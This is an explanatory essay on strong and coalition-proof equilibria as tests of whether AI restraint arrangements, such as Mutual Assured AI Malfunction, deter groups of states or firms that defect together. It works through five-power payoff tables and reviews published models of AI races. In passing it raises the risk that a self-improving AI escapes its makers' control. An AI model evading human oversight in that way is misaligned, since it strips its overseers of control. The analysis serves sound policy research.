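# Strong and coalition-proof equilibria as tests of deterrence against joint defection

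## Why deterring each player alone may not be enough

Strong equilibrium and coalition-proof equilibrium are concepts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each describes an agreement that survives even when several parties can plan together to break it. Both concepts bear on a current problem in AI policy. Under several proposals for slowing the development of very powerful AI, states or firms would hold back some kind of development, and any that didn't would face sabotage or punishment from the rest. A restraint arrangement is such an understanding together with the threat behind it. The threat may deter every party from breaking the arrangement alone but fail to deter two or three from breaking it together.

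When three powers have agreed to hold back, each can restrain (keep to the agreement) or race (pursue the forbidden development). If one races, the other two attack its data centres, and together they can set the project back so far that racing was not worthwhile. Each power can foresee this, so none races alone. But if two race together, the third is the only enforcer left, and it cannot disable two large programmes at once, even if it is as willing to act as before.

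Two powers might not defect together in practice. They would have to find each other and plan without the third noticing, and each would have to trust the other not to change sides halfway through.

### Nash equilibrium and the lone deviation

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player by that player's own standards. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, assume that states judge outcomes mainly by their survival, prosperity and position in the international system. A strategy is a full plan of action and can include conditions, so "Restrain, and help to sabotage anyone who races" is a single strategy. The threat in a restraint arrangement is therefore already part of the players'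 strategies.

The usual standard of stability is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash (1951) defined it in *Non-Cooperative Games* and proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, as long as players may choose at random among their strategies.

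Roussel and colleagues illustrate the idea with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each has a different favourite, but both would rather sit together than sit alone at their favourite. There are two stable outcomes, with both friends at the first shop or both at the second. To see what the concept misses, suppose we add a third shop that both friends like less than the other two, and they are sitting there. Neither will leave alone, because that means losing the other's company, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Yet both would be happier if they moved together to either of the other shops.

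Nash deliberately excluded joint defection from his theory, which he based on "the absence of coalitions". He assumed that each participant acts independently and neither collaborates nor communicates with the others. He contrasted this with the earlier theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which analysed games of many players through the coalitions they could form. In a cooperative game, as Nash described it, players can communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements. The governments and companies that build advanced AI fit neither description well. They communicate constantly, in public and in private, but no authority can make the great powers keep their agreements.

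A coalition is any non-empty set of players who can choose their actions together. In a joint deviation, all the members of a coalition change their strategies at once while everyone else keeps to the agreed strategy. Three powers can form seven coalitions: three with one member, three pairs, and the group of all three. Someone who checks only for Nash equilibrium considers deviations by just the three single-member coalitions.

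Much of the argument about AI restraint also stops there. The usual objection to a moratorium is about a lone defector or a lone abstainer: if the United States stops and China does not, the United States falls behind. Models that answer this objection tend to frame the problem the same way. Roussel and colleagues ask when it would be in a state's own interest to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant domains. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that a mutual pause is stable if states consider losing control bad enough relative to the prize. Under some conditions a mutual race is also stable, and the outcome then depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. The paper is a preprint that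 has not been peer reviewed. Roussel and colleagues concede in a note that the world is multipolar, but defend the two-player assumption on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are immensely concentrated.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how safeguards built into AI chips could support agreements between states, also has two players, and it estimates how confident a state must be of winning before defection looks rational. If each state values winning the race at no more than 1.5, on a scale where keeping its present holdings and position counts as about 1, and the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, then defection looks rational only to a state that thinks it has at least a 75% chance of winning by defecting. Few states acting alone could be that confident of winning.

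A state that is deterred from racing alone may not be deterred from racing with a partner. If it gives itself an even chance of winning alone, it might reasonably think its chances much better in a team of two. It would also have to share the winnings, and whether the better odds outweigh the smaller prize depends on the case. A two-player model cannot settle this, because the only possible team is the pair itself, which has no one left to race against. In the cases where Roussel and colleagues find that trust decides the outcome, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so the pair has no motive to break the pause together. The problem in the three-power example can arise only with three or more players.

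### Two stricter tests

Robert Aumann introduced a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games* (1959) and restated it in plain words in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960). A set of strategies is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can raise the payoff of all its members by switching strategies while the remaining players keep theirs. The agreement among the three powers is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because two of them gain by racing together.

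The remaining players play as before in the sense that they keep the same strategies, which can include responses to a defection. If the third power's strategy was to sabotage whoever races, it still attempts the sabotage when two race. The definition rules out new responses devised after the defection.

Aumann asked which patterns of play could last as a steady state in a game repeated without end. He showed that the payoffs in these steady states are the ones he called acceptable, meaning that for any coalition, the players outside it can prevent its members from all doing better. Deterrence against a group has to achieve very nearly the same thing. But Aumann also gave an example of a game with no acceptable outcome. In such a game, whatever the players settle on, the members of some coalition can all do better, and the other players cannot stop them.

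Almost three decades later, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) introduced the second test in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*. They considered settings in which players can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Rival states are in roughly this position, between Nash's isolated players and a cooperative game in which an umpire enforces agreements. An agreement in this setting must be self-enforcing, meaning that the parties want to keep it without being compelled. They pointed out that passing Nash's test is necessary for this but not sufficient, because a group may still be able to arrange a plausible deviation that benefits all its members.

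So far this agrees with Aumann, but the same doubt also applies to the group that deviates. If nobody can enforce the original agreement, nobody can enforce an agreement to deviate from it either. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, therefore criticise the strong test for requiring an agreement to withstand deviations that some of the deviators would then abandon. Suppose two of the three powers plan to race together, but each would do better still by letting the other go ahead and then helping the third power to sabotage it. Each can see that the other is thinking the same. Such a plan poses little danger to the arrangement, but it still makes the arrangement fail the strong test.

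A coalition-proof equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no coalition has a deviation that both benefits all its members and would survive further deviations by smaller groups inside the coalition. Every strong equilibrium is also coalition-proof, because in a strong equilibrium no coalition has a deviation that benefits all its members. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but Moreno and Wooders note that some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, whether under their own version of the concept or earlier ones.

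From the start, economists applied coalition-proof equilibrium to problems that resemble AI restraint. The companion paper *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) used it to study industries in which a few firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and established firms' efforts to deter newcomers from entering a market. As in the AI race, a few large players are each tempted to expand at the others' expense.

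### The threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring a race to superintelligence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the proposal that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and defended it against its critics.

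Capable states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that they see as an imminent danger to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the means already exist. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily bury them out of reach of conventional weapons. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply chains for the best chips for months or years. Hardening itself against all of this would take a state time and money that it could otherwise spend on the race.

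They most want to deter an intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. They single it out because it could turn one state's narrow lead into an overwhelming one. They expect the step from recursion to superintelligence to take months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. They do not insist on precise red lines and think some ambiguity can help, provided that states keep talking about what they would tolerate.

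Nuclear deterrence, on which MAIM is modeled, works by retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, states instead disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeds, and Hendrycks and Khoja infer from this that the threat works even if the victim never learns who disrupted its project. They also want to supplement sabotage with escalating measures, so that a state can signal alarm before it does anything drastic, and eventually with inspections and other ways to verify what each side is doing. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, but it is still a restraint arrangement in the sense used above, because each state holds back in the expectation that the others will wreck its project if it does not.

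Critics have questioned whether MAIM's threat is credible and whether states could see enough of each other's work to act on it. The argument for MAIM also assumes that a state will defect alone. Hendrycks and Khoja write throughout of one state that gains *sole* access to superintelligence, and of rivals who cannot trust that state with it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the same proposal, likewise expresses the hope that the prospect of sabotage will keep states from "pursuing unilateral power". If two states ran a project together, a third state that felt endangered by it would have the same reason to attack. But the argument that MAIM deters states is about a lone bid, and applying it to a joint bid requires further argument.

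When two powers make the bid together, each has a share in the result. The fear of being shut out, which is supposed to drive states to sabotage, no longer applies to either of them in the same way, so both stop acting as enforcers. If they are the two states with the best cyber forces, most of the capacity for sabotage is no longer available for enforcement, and they can use it to protect the project instead.

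Hendrycks and Khoja argue, however, that even the allies of a state that began an intelligence recursion would be gravely concerned, because it might escape its makers' control altogether. A partner inside the project runs the same risk as an outsider, which may make joint defection less attractive. Two governments would see little to gain from racing together if they took this danger seriously, and MAIM might then deter them with hardly any enforcers. They would see a good deal to gain if they thought the danger remote. Whether MAIM deters joint defection therefore depends on how the players value the outcomes, as well as on how many of them are left to enforce it.

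To settle such a case, an analyst first writes the arrangement down as a game, with its players, their options and their payoffs. The strong test comes next because it is the more demanding of the two, and an arrangement that passes it needs no further check against coalitions. If some group could gain by deviating, the analyst uses the coalition-proof test to find out whether that group would hold together. Both tests assume that the members of a coalition can plan together, so the analyst must check who can talk in private. Both also assume that the enforcers follow their announced strategy, so the analyst must check whether they would really carry out the sabotage once it became costly or dangerous to them. The result can then be applied to actual states and firms, whose payoffs are far less certain than those in an example. If the arrangement fails, the analyst knows which coalition can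 break it and can look for a change in the payoffs, the monitoring or the threat that would remove that coalition's reason to try.

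## Writing the restraint arrangement down as a game

A restraint arrangement may be a treaty, a set of public statements, or only a shared expectation. To write it down as a game, an analyst has to choose the players, their options and payoffs, and how likely the enforcers are to stop a racing group of a given size. Each choice can change the result of the tests.

### Choosing the players

A player is anyone who can decide independently whether to join a deviation. A government and the AI firms on its territory can count as one player if the government actually controls what the firms build. If a firm could hide a training run from its government, or make a deal with a foreign partner that the government would reject, the two are separate players. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as one rational actor but acknowledge that a party facing re-election every four years may choose policies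 that conflict with the nation's long-term interest.

Alliances raise the same problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the race as one between two major states or blocs. An analyst can safely treat a bloc as one player only if its members would all race or all restrain. Five separate powers can form 31 coalitions. If the analyst merges them into a bloc of three and a bloc of two, only three coalitions remain: each bloc alone, and both together. The merged game leaves out the possibility that a member of the larger bloc leaves to race with the other two powers. It also leaves out splits among the three, so the coalition-proof test can't check whether some of them would break from a joint defection by their bloc.

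### Writing the threat as a conditional strategy

The simplest model gives each player two options, restrain and race. But it leaves out the threat, and both tests then give the wrong answer, because they hold the outsiders' strategies fixed. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) gives the strong test in symbols. For every coalition S and every alternative plan τ that S could adopt, at least one member i of S must satisfy

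u_i(σ) ≥ u_i(σ_−S, τ_S)

Here u_i is the payoff of player i, σ is the agreed set of strategies, and σ_−S is the outsiders' part of it. If the outsiders' strategies are just the action "restrain", they keep restraining while the coalition races, and nobody attacks. An arrangement that relies on a threat would then appear unable to deter even a lone racer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a race in which two players compete for a prize of 100 over nine rounds on average. In each round a player can develop safely, or faster but unsafely, and unsafe rounds add to the risk of an accident in which the winner loses everything. Suppose strategies are bare actions, so that each player must choose at the start between always safe and always unsafe. The rival can't react to a switch, so only the risk of an accident can deter it. Two safe players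 expect 59 each, while a player who switches to always unsafe gets 121.6 if no accident happens. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if constant unsafe play carries an accident risk of at least about 51.5%.

To include the threat, the analyst can write the game in two stages. Each power first restrains or races, and then those that restrained see who raced and decide whether to strike. A strategy specifies a power's first choice and its response to every possible group of racers. In a game with five powers, the other four can form 15 such groups. "Restrain, and strike whoever races" gives the same response to all 15. A more cautious government might plan to strike one or two racers but not three. The two strategies lead to the same behavior as long as everyone restrains, and differ only in how they respond to a large joint defection.

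MAIM is also a conditional threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines the threat for a bid by one state, so an analyst modeling it as a game has to add what the rivals do when several states bid together.

The response to a defection can be racing rather than sabotage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A strategy sets a firm's speed after every possible history. Under a grim trigger strategy, each firm develops no faster than safety research advances for as long as both have done so, and races forever once either departs. They show that, when the disaster risk is low enough for mutual racing to be a credible punishment, this strategy sustains restraint exactly when each firm does at least as well from permanent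 restraint as from permanent racing. If firms can keep new models secret for a while before deploying them, restraint at intermediate levels of risk survives only if that delay is short enough.

### The five-power example

Five identical powers have agreed to restrain. Each has two strategies: restrain and strike whoever races, or race. If all five restrain, each gets 10.

If s of the five powers race, the other 5 − s are the enforcers, and they stop the racers with probability (5 − s)/5, so each enforcer adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. If the enforcers succeed, each racer loses 20, which represents wrecked data centres and wasted investment, and each enforcer keeps its 10. If the enforcers fail, the racers share a prize of 100 equally, and each enforcer gets 0 because it is then at the mercy of the winners. For now, striking does not reduce the enforcers' payoffs; a later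 section changes this assumption.

For s from 1 to 4, a racer gets away with it with probability s/5 and then receives 100/s. Its expected payoff is

(s/5) × (100/s) − ((5 − s)/5) × 20 = 20 − (20 − 4s) = 4s

A power that restrains while s others race expects 10 × (5 − s)/5, or 10 − 2s.

| Racers (s) | Enforcers | Chance that the racers are stopped | Payoff to each racer | Payoff to each non-racer |
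|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – | – | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 60% | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 40% | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 4 | – |

In the last row, the example assumes a payoff of 4 for each of the five racers, rather than the 20 the formula would give. When everyone races, there is no outsider to gain an advantage over, and all five face their rivals' programmes and the danger of an accident.

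In this example, a racer gains from having partners only because each one leaves one fewer enforcer. A larger group succeeds more often but splits the prize more ways. These effects cancel exactly, so each racer's expected share of the prize is always 20. The expected loss from being stopped falls from 16 for a lone racer to 12 in a pair, 8 in a group of three and 4 in a group of four. A power that races alone expects a net gain of 4 and gives up 10, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, although racers in a group of three or four expect more than 10.

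### The least certain inputs

The payoff of 10 stands for everything a power gets when nobody races, including its safety and whatever benefits slower AI development still brings. Nobody can measure this value directly. If it were 7, two powers racing together would already gain, and if it were 17, not even four would.

Roussel and colleagues' model of two states shows how much can depend on judgements of this kind. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and C is the harm if an AI escapes control. W measures how much better it is to win than to lose, and is 1 if the winner takes everything. Another parameter represents uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence can be built. For two equally capable states with W = 1 and the uncertainty parameter at 0.1, their formula implies that neither gains by breaking a mutual pause if C is at least about 1.6. Either doubling the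 uncertainty parameter or reducing W to 0.7 lowers this threshold to about 0.8. Two governments could reasonably differ by this much in their estimates.

By contrast, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe, C, has no effect on when states deploy. In his game, the first of two states to deploy advanced AI takes most of its value, and both suffer equally if it goes wrong. C therefore appears in both the payoff to leading and the payoff to following, and it cancels when a state compares them. This comparison assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway. Roussel and colleagues instead compare racing with a mutual pause that removes the danger. Theirs is the right comparison for a restraint arrangement, because the question is whether a power would abandon mutual restraint. Tan's result matters more once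 a state expects the arrangement to collapse.

The size of the prize is just as uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field) could dominate the others completely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that analysts disagree about this. Some fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. In the five-power example, a prize of 50 instead of 100 would leave even four racers with 6 each, so no group would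 gain by racing. With a prize of 200, a power racing alone would expect 24.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a two-player table to set out the case for racing. Each player gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters. The order is enough when the outcome of each choice is certain, but in the five-power example, racing is a gamble between a prize and a loss, and its expected value depends on how large they are.

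The stopping probability may be the hardest input to estimate, since it depends on secret capabilities for both attack and defence. The example's straight-line rule is convenient, but other rules are plausible. Suppose each enforcer attacks separately with a one-in-three chance of success, and one success is enough to stop all the racers. Four enforcers still stop a lone racer about 80% of the time. But two enforcers now succeed about 55% of the time instead of 40%, so three racers expect about 4 each instead of 12. Four racers expect exactly 10, the same as from restraint, so they gain nothing by racing. Alternatively, sabotage might work only if at least three powers take part. Two racers would then be certain to fail, but three would be certain to succeed and get 33 each. All of these rules deter a lone racer, so an analyst cannot determine which is right from evidence that no power races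 alone.

Even the general type of game can be unclear. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match descriptions of AI risks to six standard two-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. The model classified 604 of the 1,612 risks as strategic and matched each of these to three games on average. The matching was deliberately inclusive, but it suggests that a description in words often fits several sets of payoffs. An analyst should therefore run the tests on a range of payoffs.

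### Prizes that cannot be shared and powers that stand aside

The example assumes that successful racers split the prize equally. That may be realistic if the prize is money or access to a jointly owned system, but it is less realistic if the prize is military supremacy, or if one partner holds the model and can lock the others out.

Suppose three powers race and everyone knows that the strongest will keep the whole prize. The strongest expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52. The other two risk the same punishment with no chance of the prize, so they expect −8 each and won't join. But the three together would expect 36 from racing, against 30 from restraint, so the strongest could promise the others enough of its winnings to make all three better off. Whether this coalition is a threat depends on whether the other two would believe that promise, since nobody could force the strongest power to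 keep it after it had won.

An analyst who assumes that players can freely transfer their gains should therefore compare the coalition's total payoff before and after the deviation. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) does this for a general Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. It describes contracts, signed before play begins, under which every deviating coalition's total payoff falls, so cooperation is a strong equilibrium even if players can compensate one another. Where transfers are impossible, this standard is too strict because it counts coalitions whose weaker members would refuse to take part.

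Sharing can also make a race less likely. In Tan's model, the follower receives a share S of the value of a successful system. A state will rush to deploy first once that value reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of deployment and π is the probability that the system is safe. Giving the follower a quarter of the value doubles this threshold compared with no sharing, and the incentive to be first disappears as the share approaches a half. A promise to share with every power therefore supports restraint, but the ability to share only among partners makes a joint deviation easier to organise.

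Modellers can also easily count a neutral power as an enforcer by mistake. Suppose one of the five powers restrains but refuses to strike. A lone racer then faces three enforcers instead of four, and the chance that they stop it falls from 80% to 60%. Its expected payoff rises from 4 to 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = 28, so the arrangement no longer deters even a lone racer. Because the refusal is worth 24 to the racer, it could also pay a power to stay neutral. If powers might stay neutral, the game needs a third strategy, "restrain but do not strike". It may also need extra players, such as a country without its own frontier AI programme that could host the racers' data centres or sell them chips.

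### What published models test

Most recent models of AI races have only two players. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a verified pause between the United States and China, where the danger is again that one country defects alone. Both countries benefit if both hold back, but one that holds back alone is exposed. The pause holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing, which lets a country that cheats catch up with the frozen frontier sooner.

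Fudenberg and Koh also define a deviation as a change of strategy by one firm while the other keeps its own. But they find that, under some conditions, both firms can earn more by allowing each other turns at risky development than by steady pacing. Steady pacing would then fail the strong test, because the two firms could switch to the other plan together. This would not be a failure of deterrence in the usual sense, since the switch would harm neither firm, though it might harm the public.

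In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on research to make AI more capable. A company that moves faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have at stake. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. He assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the competition so that they choose this share. The companies then pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, and a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan thus compares a race, restraint by one company, and restraint by all three. His main results do not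 include the case in which two companies leave the common rule together, though the model has enough players to examine it.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a race game with two to five companies. As in the five-power example, a prize of 100 goes to the leader, or is split equally between tied leaders, and the other payoffs depend on how many companies choose the unsafe option. With five players, a company earns about 1.1 per round if it alone is unsafe and 0.8 if all are. But the risk that a winner loses everything depends only on how often it chose the unsafe option itself. The game has no enforcers for partners to protect each other against, so it leaves out the main reason for joint defection in the five-power example. The paper compares the models' play with human play and with four simple strategies for individual players,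 two of which copy the opponent's last move.

| Model | Players | What holds a racer back | Change of behaviour examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | 2 states | Cost of losing control | One state races |
| Tan | 2 states | Cost of deployment | One state deploys first |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | 2 countries | The other country's response | One country advances in secret |
| Fudenberg and Koh | 2 firms | Disaster risk and the rival's response | One firm changes its strategy |
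| Gan | 3 firms | Shared risk of catastrophe | One firm slows down, or all follow a common rule |
| Pham and colleagues | 2 to 5 firms | The winner's own risk of a setback | Individual players' choices |

None of the results in the table shows whether several players could gain by breaking an arrangement together while others try to stop them. Roussel and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work. Drawing on an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, they expect that more players would narrow the conditions under which a pause is rational. That expectation concerns states choosing individually, and coalitions could narrow the conditions further.

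## Testing against every possible group: strong equilibrium

To run the strong test on a restraint arrangement, an analyst needs the game's payoffs and a list of every group that could form.

### The definition and the procedure

A coalition S is a blocking coalition if it has a joint strategy τ_S that gives every member a higher payoff than the agreed strategies σ:

u_i(τ_S, σ_−S) > u_i(σ) for every member i of S

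A strong equilibrium is an agreement with no blocking coalition. A player who would gain by deviating alone is a blocking coalition of one, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

*On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2017) gives an algorithm for testing whether an arrangement meets the definition. For each coalition in turn, the algorithm holds the outsiders' strategies fixed and looks for a plan that benefits every member. If it finds one, it stops and returns the coalition and its plan, which shows the analyst who could break the arrangement and how. With n players there are 2^n − 1 coalitions to check, because each player is either in or out and the empty group doesn't count.

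Each coalition may also have many possible deviations. If every player has two strategies, a group of three has eight joint actions, seven of which depart from the agreement. Five players with two strategies each can form 31 coalitions, which have 211 deviations between them. Most of these are redundant, because if one member keeps its agreed strategy while the others switch, the others could have made the same change as a smaller coalition. The analyst therefore only has to check deviations in which every member changes its strategy, which leaves one per coalition when each player has two strategies.

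### Running the test on the five powers

In the five-power example, each coalition has only one plan, for all its members to race. The powers are identical, so coalitions of the same size get the same result, and five comparisons, one for each size, are enough.

| Members | Coalitions of this size | Payoff to each if all members race | Better than restraint at 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | No |
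| 2 | 10 | 8 | No |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | No |

No power gains by abandoning restraint alone or with one other, but any three can gain by racing together, and any four can gain more. So 15 of the 31 possible coalitions are blocking coalitions. The arrangement would pass the test only if restraint were worth at least 16 to each power, because four powers racing together would then no longer gain.

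The grand coalition doesn't block, because a race among all five powers is worth only 4 to each. An analyst who checked only each power alone and all five together would have found no profitable defection.

Gatti and colleagues show that a test for strong equilibrium must also consider coalitions whose members randomise. For Nash equilibrium, it is enough to check deviations that don't involve randomising, because a player who gains by randomising would also gain from at least one of the strategies in the mixture. This doesn't hold for joint deviations. In one of their examples, two players get 1 each at a Nash equilibrium, and no other outcome without randomising gives both of them more. But both expect more than 1 if each randomises evenly between its other two strategies.

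The same thing happens among the five powers. Suppose they draw lots, the loser keeps to the agreement, and the other four race. Before the draw, each power has a four-in-five chance of 16 and a one-in-five chance of 2, for an expected payoff of 13.2. This exceeds 10, so the lottery makes the grand coalition a sixteenth blocking coalition. Game theorists call a plan in which players randomise together a correlated strategy. The lottery does not help pairs, since no member of a deviating pair gets more than 10, whatever the two do.

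### Strict gains, small groups and scores

Strong equilibrium rules out only deviations in which every coalition member strictly gains. Feldman, Meir and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Stability Scores*, also define a super-strong equilibrium, which rules out any deviation that helps at least one member and hurts none. They illustrate the difference with six users who each choose one of four identical resources in each of two rounds. We can think of the resources as servers, where a user's delay in each round equals the number of users on the same server. If two users share a server and one of them moves to a server with a single user, the mover's delay is still 2, but the delay of the user left behind falls to 1. Some allocations in this game are strong equilibria, but none is super-strong, because some pair can always make a deviation of this kind.

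The weaker condition matters when a party has little at stake. A country without its own AI programme might neither gain nor lose by letting a racing group use its data centres. Under the strict definition, a coalition that includes this country does not block, because the country gains nothing. But an arrangement that relies on an indifferent country refusing is fragile, since any small favour would persuade it to join. If a group needs such a country to succeed, the super-strong test is safer.

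An analyst can relax the test by limiting the size of the coalitions. A k-strong equilibrium is safe against coalitions of up to k players, so 1-strong is the same as Nash and n-strong is the full test. Restraint among the five powers is 2-strong but not 3-strong. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, justify the limit by arguing that often only small coalitions can form in practice. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, likewise note that large ones are difficult to form and coordinate. In the five-power example, though, the larger groups have the most to gain, so a limit of two or three leaves out the most tempting deviations. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a coalition is to form if three of the powers are already allies with shared intelligence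 and joint planning staffs.

Kapron and Samieefar also discuss resilient equilibrium, in which no member of a coalition up to a given size can gain from a joint deviation. This is stricter, because a deviation counts even if some of the deviators lose. Suppose one of the five powers races and a second restrains but refuses to strike. The racer expects 28 and its partner only 6, so the pair does not block in the usual sense. The pair would still be dangerous if the racer could order its partner to stand aside, as a great power might order a client state.

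These versions all give a yes or no. To compare arrangements that fail, Feldman and colleagues propose a stability score, which lists the number of blocking coalitions of each size. The score for the five powers depends on how much restraint is worth:

| Value of restraint to each power | Blocking coalitions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 10, 10, 5, 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 0, 0, 10, 5, 0 | 15 |
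| 13 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 5 |
| 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Feldman and colleagues rank two arrangements by the smallest coalition size at which their scores differ. They prefer the one with fewer blocking coalitions of that size, because small groups form and hold together more easily. In the server example, this ranking separates three Nash equilibrium allocations. If the same two pairs share a server in both rounds, the members of each pair can take turns moving away, which cuts each member's total cost from 4 to 3. If the users change partners between rounds, no pair can do this, but one group of four can. The third allocation has no blocking coalition.

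The ranking gives absolute priority to small groups, so an arrangement with a single blocking pair ranks below one that every group of three or four can break. The score also treats two close allies and two bitter enemies as equally likely partners. Feldman and colleagues attach little significance to the difference between, say, 15 and 19 blocking coalitions. The scores are more useful for showing how stability changes with some feature of the game, as it does here with the value of restraint.

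### When members can pay one another

If the powers can make side payments to one another, a coalition blocks an outcome whenever deviating would raise its members' total payoff. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2018), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, note that even fewer games have an outcome that meets this stricter standard. Any such outcome must have the highest total payoff in the game, because otherwise the grand coalition could move to one that does and divide the gain.

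Side payments matter most when a racer can use them to buy off enforcers. Suppose the five powers have the third strategy of restraining without striking. One power decides to race and promises each of the other four a little over 10 if they stand aside. With no enforcers left, it is certain to win the prize of 100. It pays out just over 40 and keeps nearly 60. Each of the others gets slightly more than it had under restraint.

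The racer doesn't need to buy off all four. A power that stands aside keeps its 10 if the remaining enforcers stop the racer and loses it if they fail. So a promise of slightly more than 10, payable only if the racer wins, is enough to make standing aside attractive, however many others accept.

| Enforcers bought off | Chance that the racer wins | Promised payments | Racer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
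| 0 | 20% | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 40% | 10 | 24 |
| 2 | 60% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 80% | 30 | 52 |
| 4 | 100% | 40 | 60 |

The table puts the promise at exactly 10 each, so the racer's true payoff is slightly lower in every row but the first. Buying even one enforcer raises the racer's payoff from 4 to about 24. Every coalition except the five single powers can now break the arrangement, including pairs, which couldn't before. For the arrangement to survive every such bargain, restraint would have to be worth about 23.6 to each power instead of 16.

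Under this bargain, however, the racer pays only after it has won, when nobody can make it hand over 40 of the prize. Each enforcer can foresee this, and if it expects no payment, it does better to strike. If the racer pays in advance instead, an enforcer can take the money and strike anyway. A series of small secret payments over time might solve this problem, but that isn't possible in a game played once.

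A side payment is more believable when the racer can hand over something it can't take back, such as territory or a copy of the model. An analyst should therefore run the test both with and without payments. If the arrangement fails only when payments are possible, its safety depends on whether the racer could make a credible promise to pay.

### Games that no agreement can make safe

In many games, no set of strategies passes the strong test. The simplest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but the two players can raise their payoffs from 0.2 to 0.6 by switching to cooperation together. Every outcome therefore has a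 blocking coalition, and Liu and colleagues prove that there is still no strong equilibrium when players can correlate their strategies.

The payoff table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to set out the case for racing has the same form, so it has no strong equilibrium either. Mutual racing fails the test because both players would prefer mutual restraint. This failure is good news for anyone who wants restraint, provided the players can hold each other to it.

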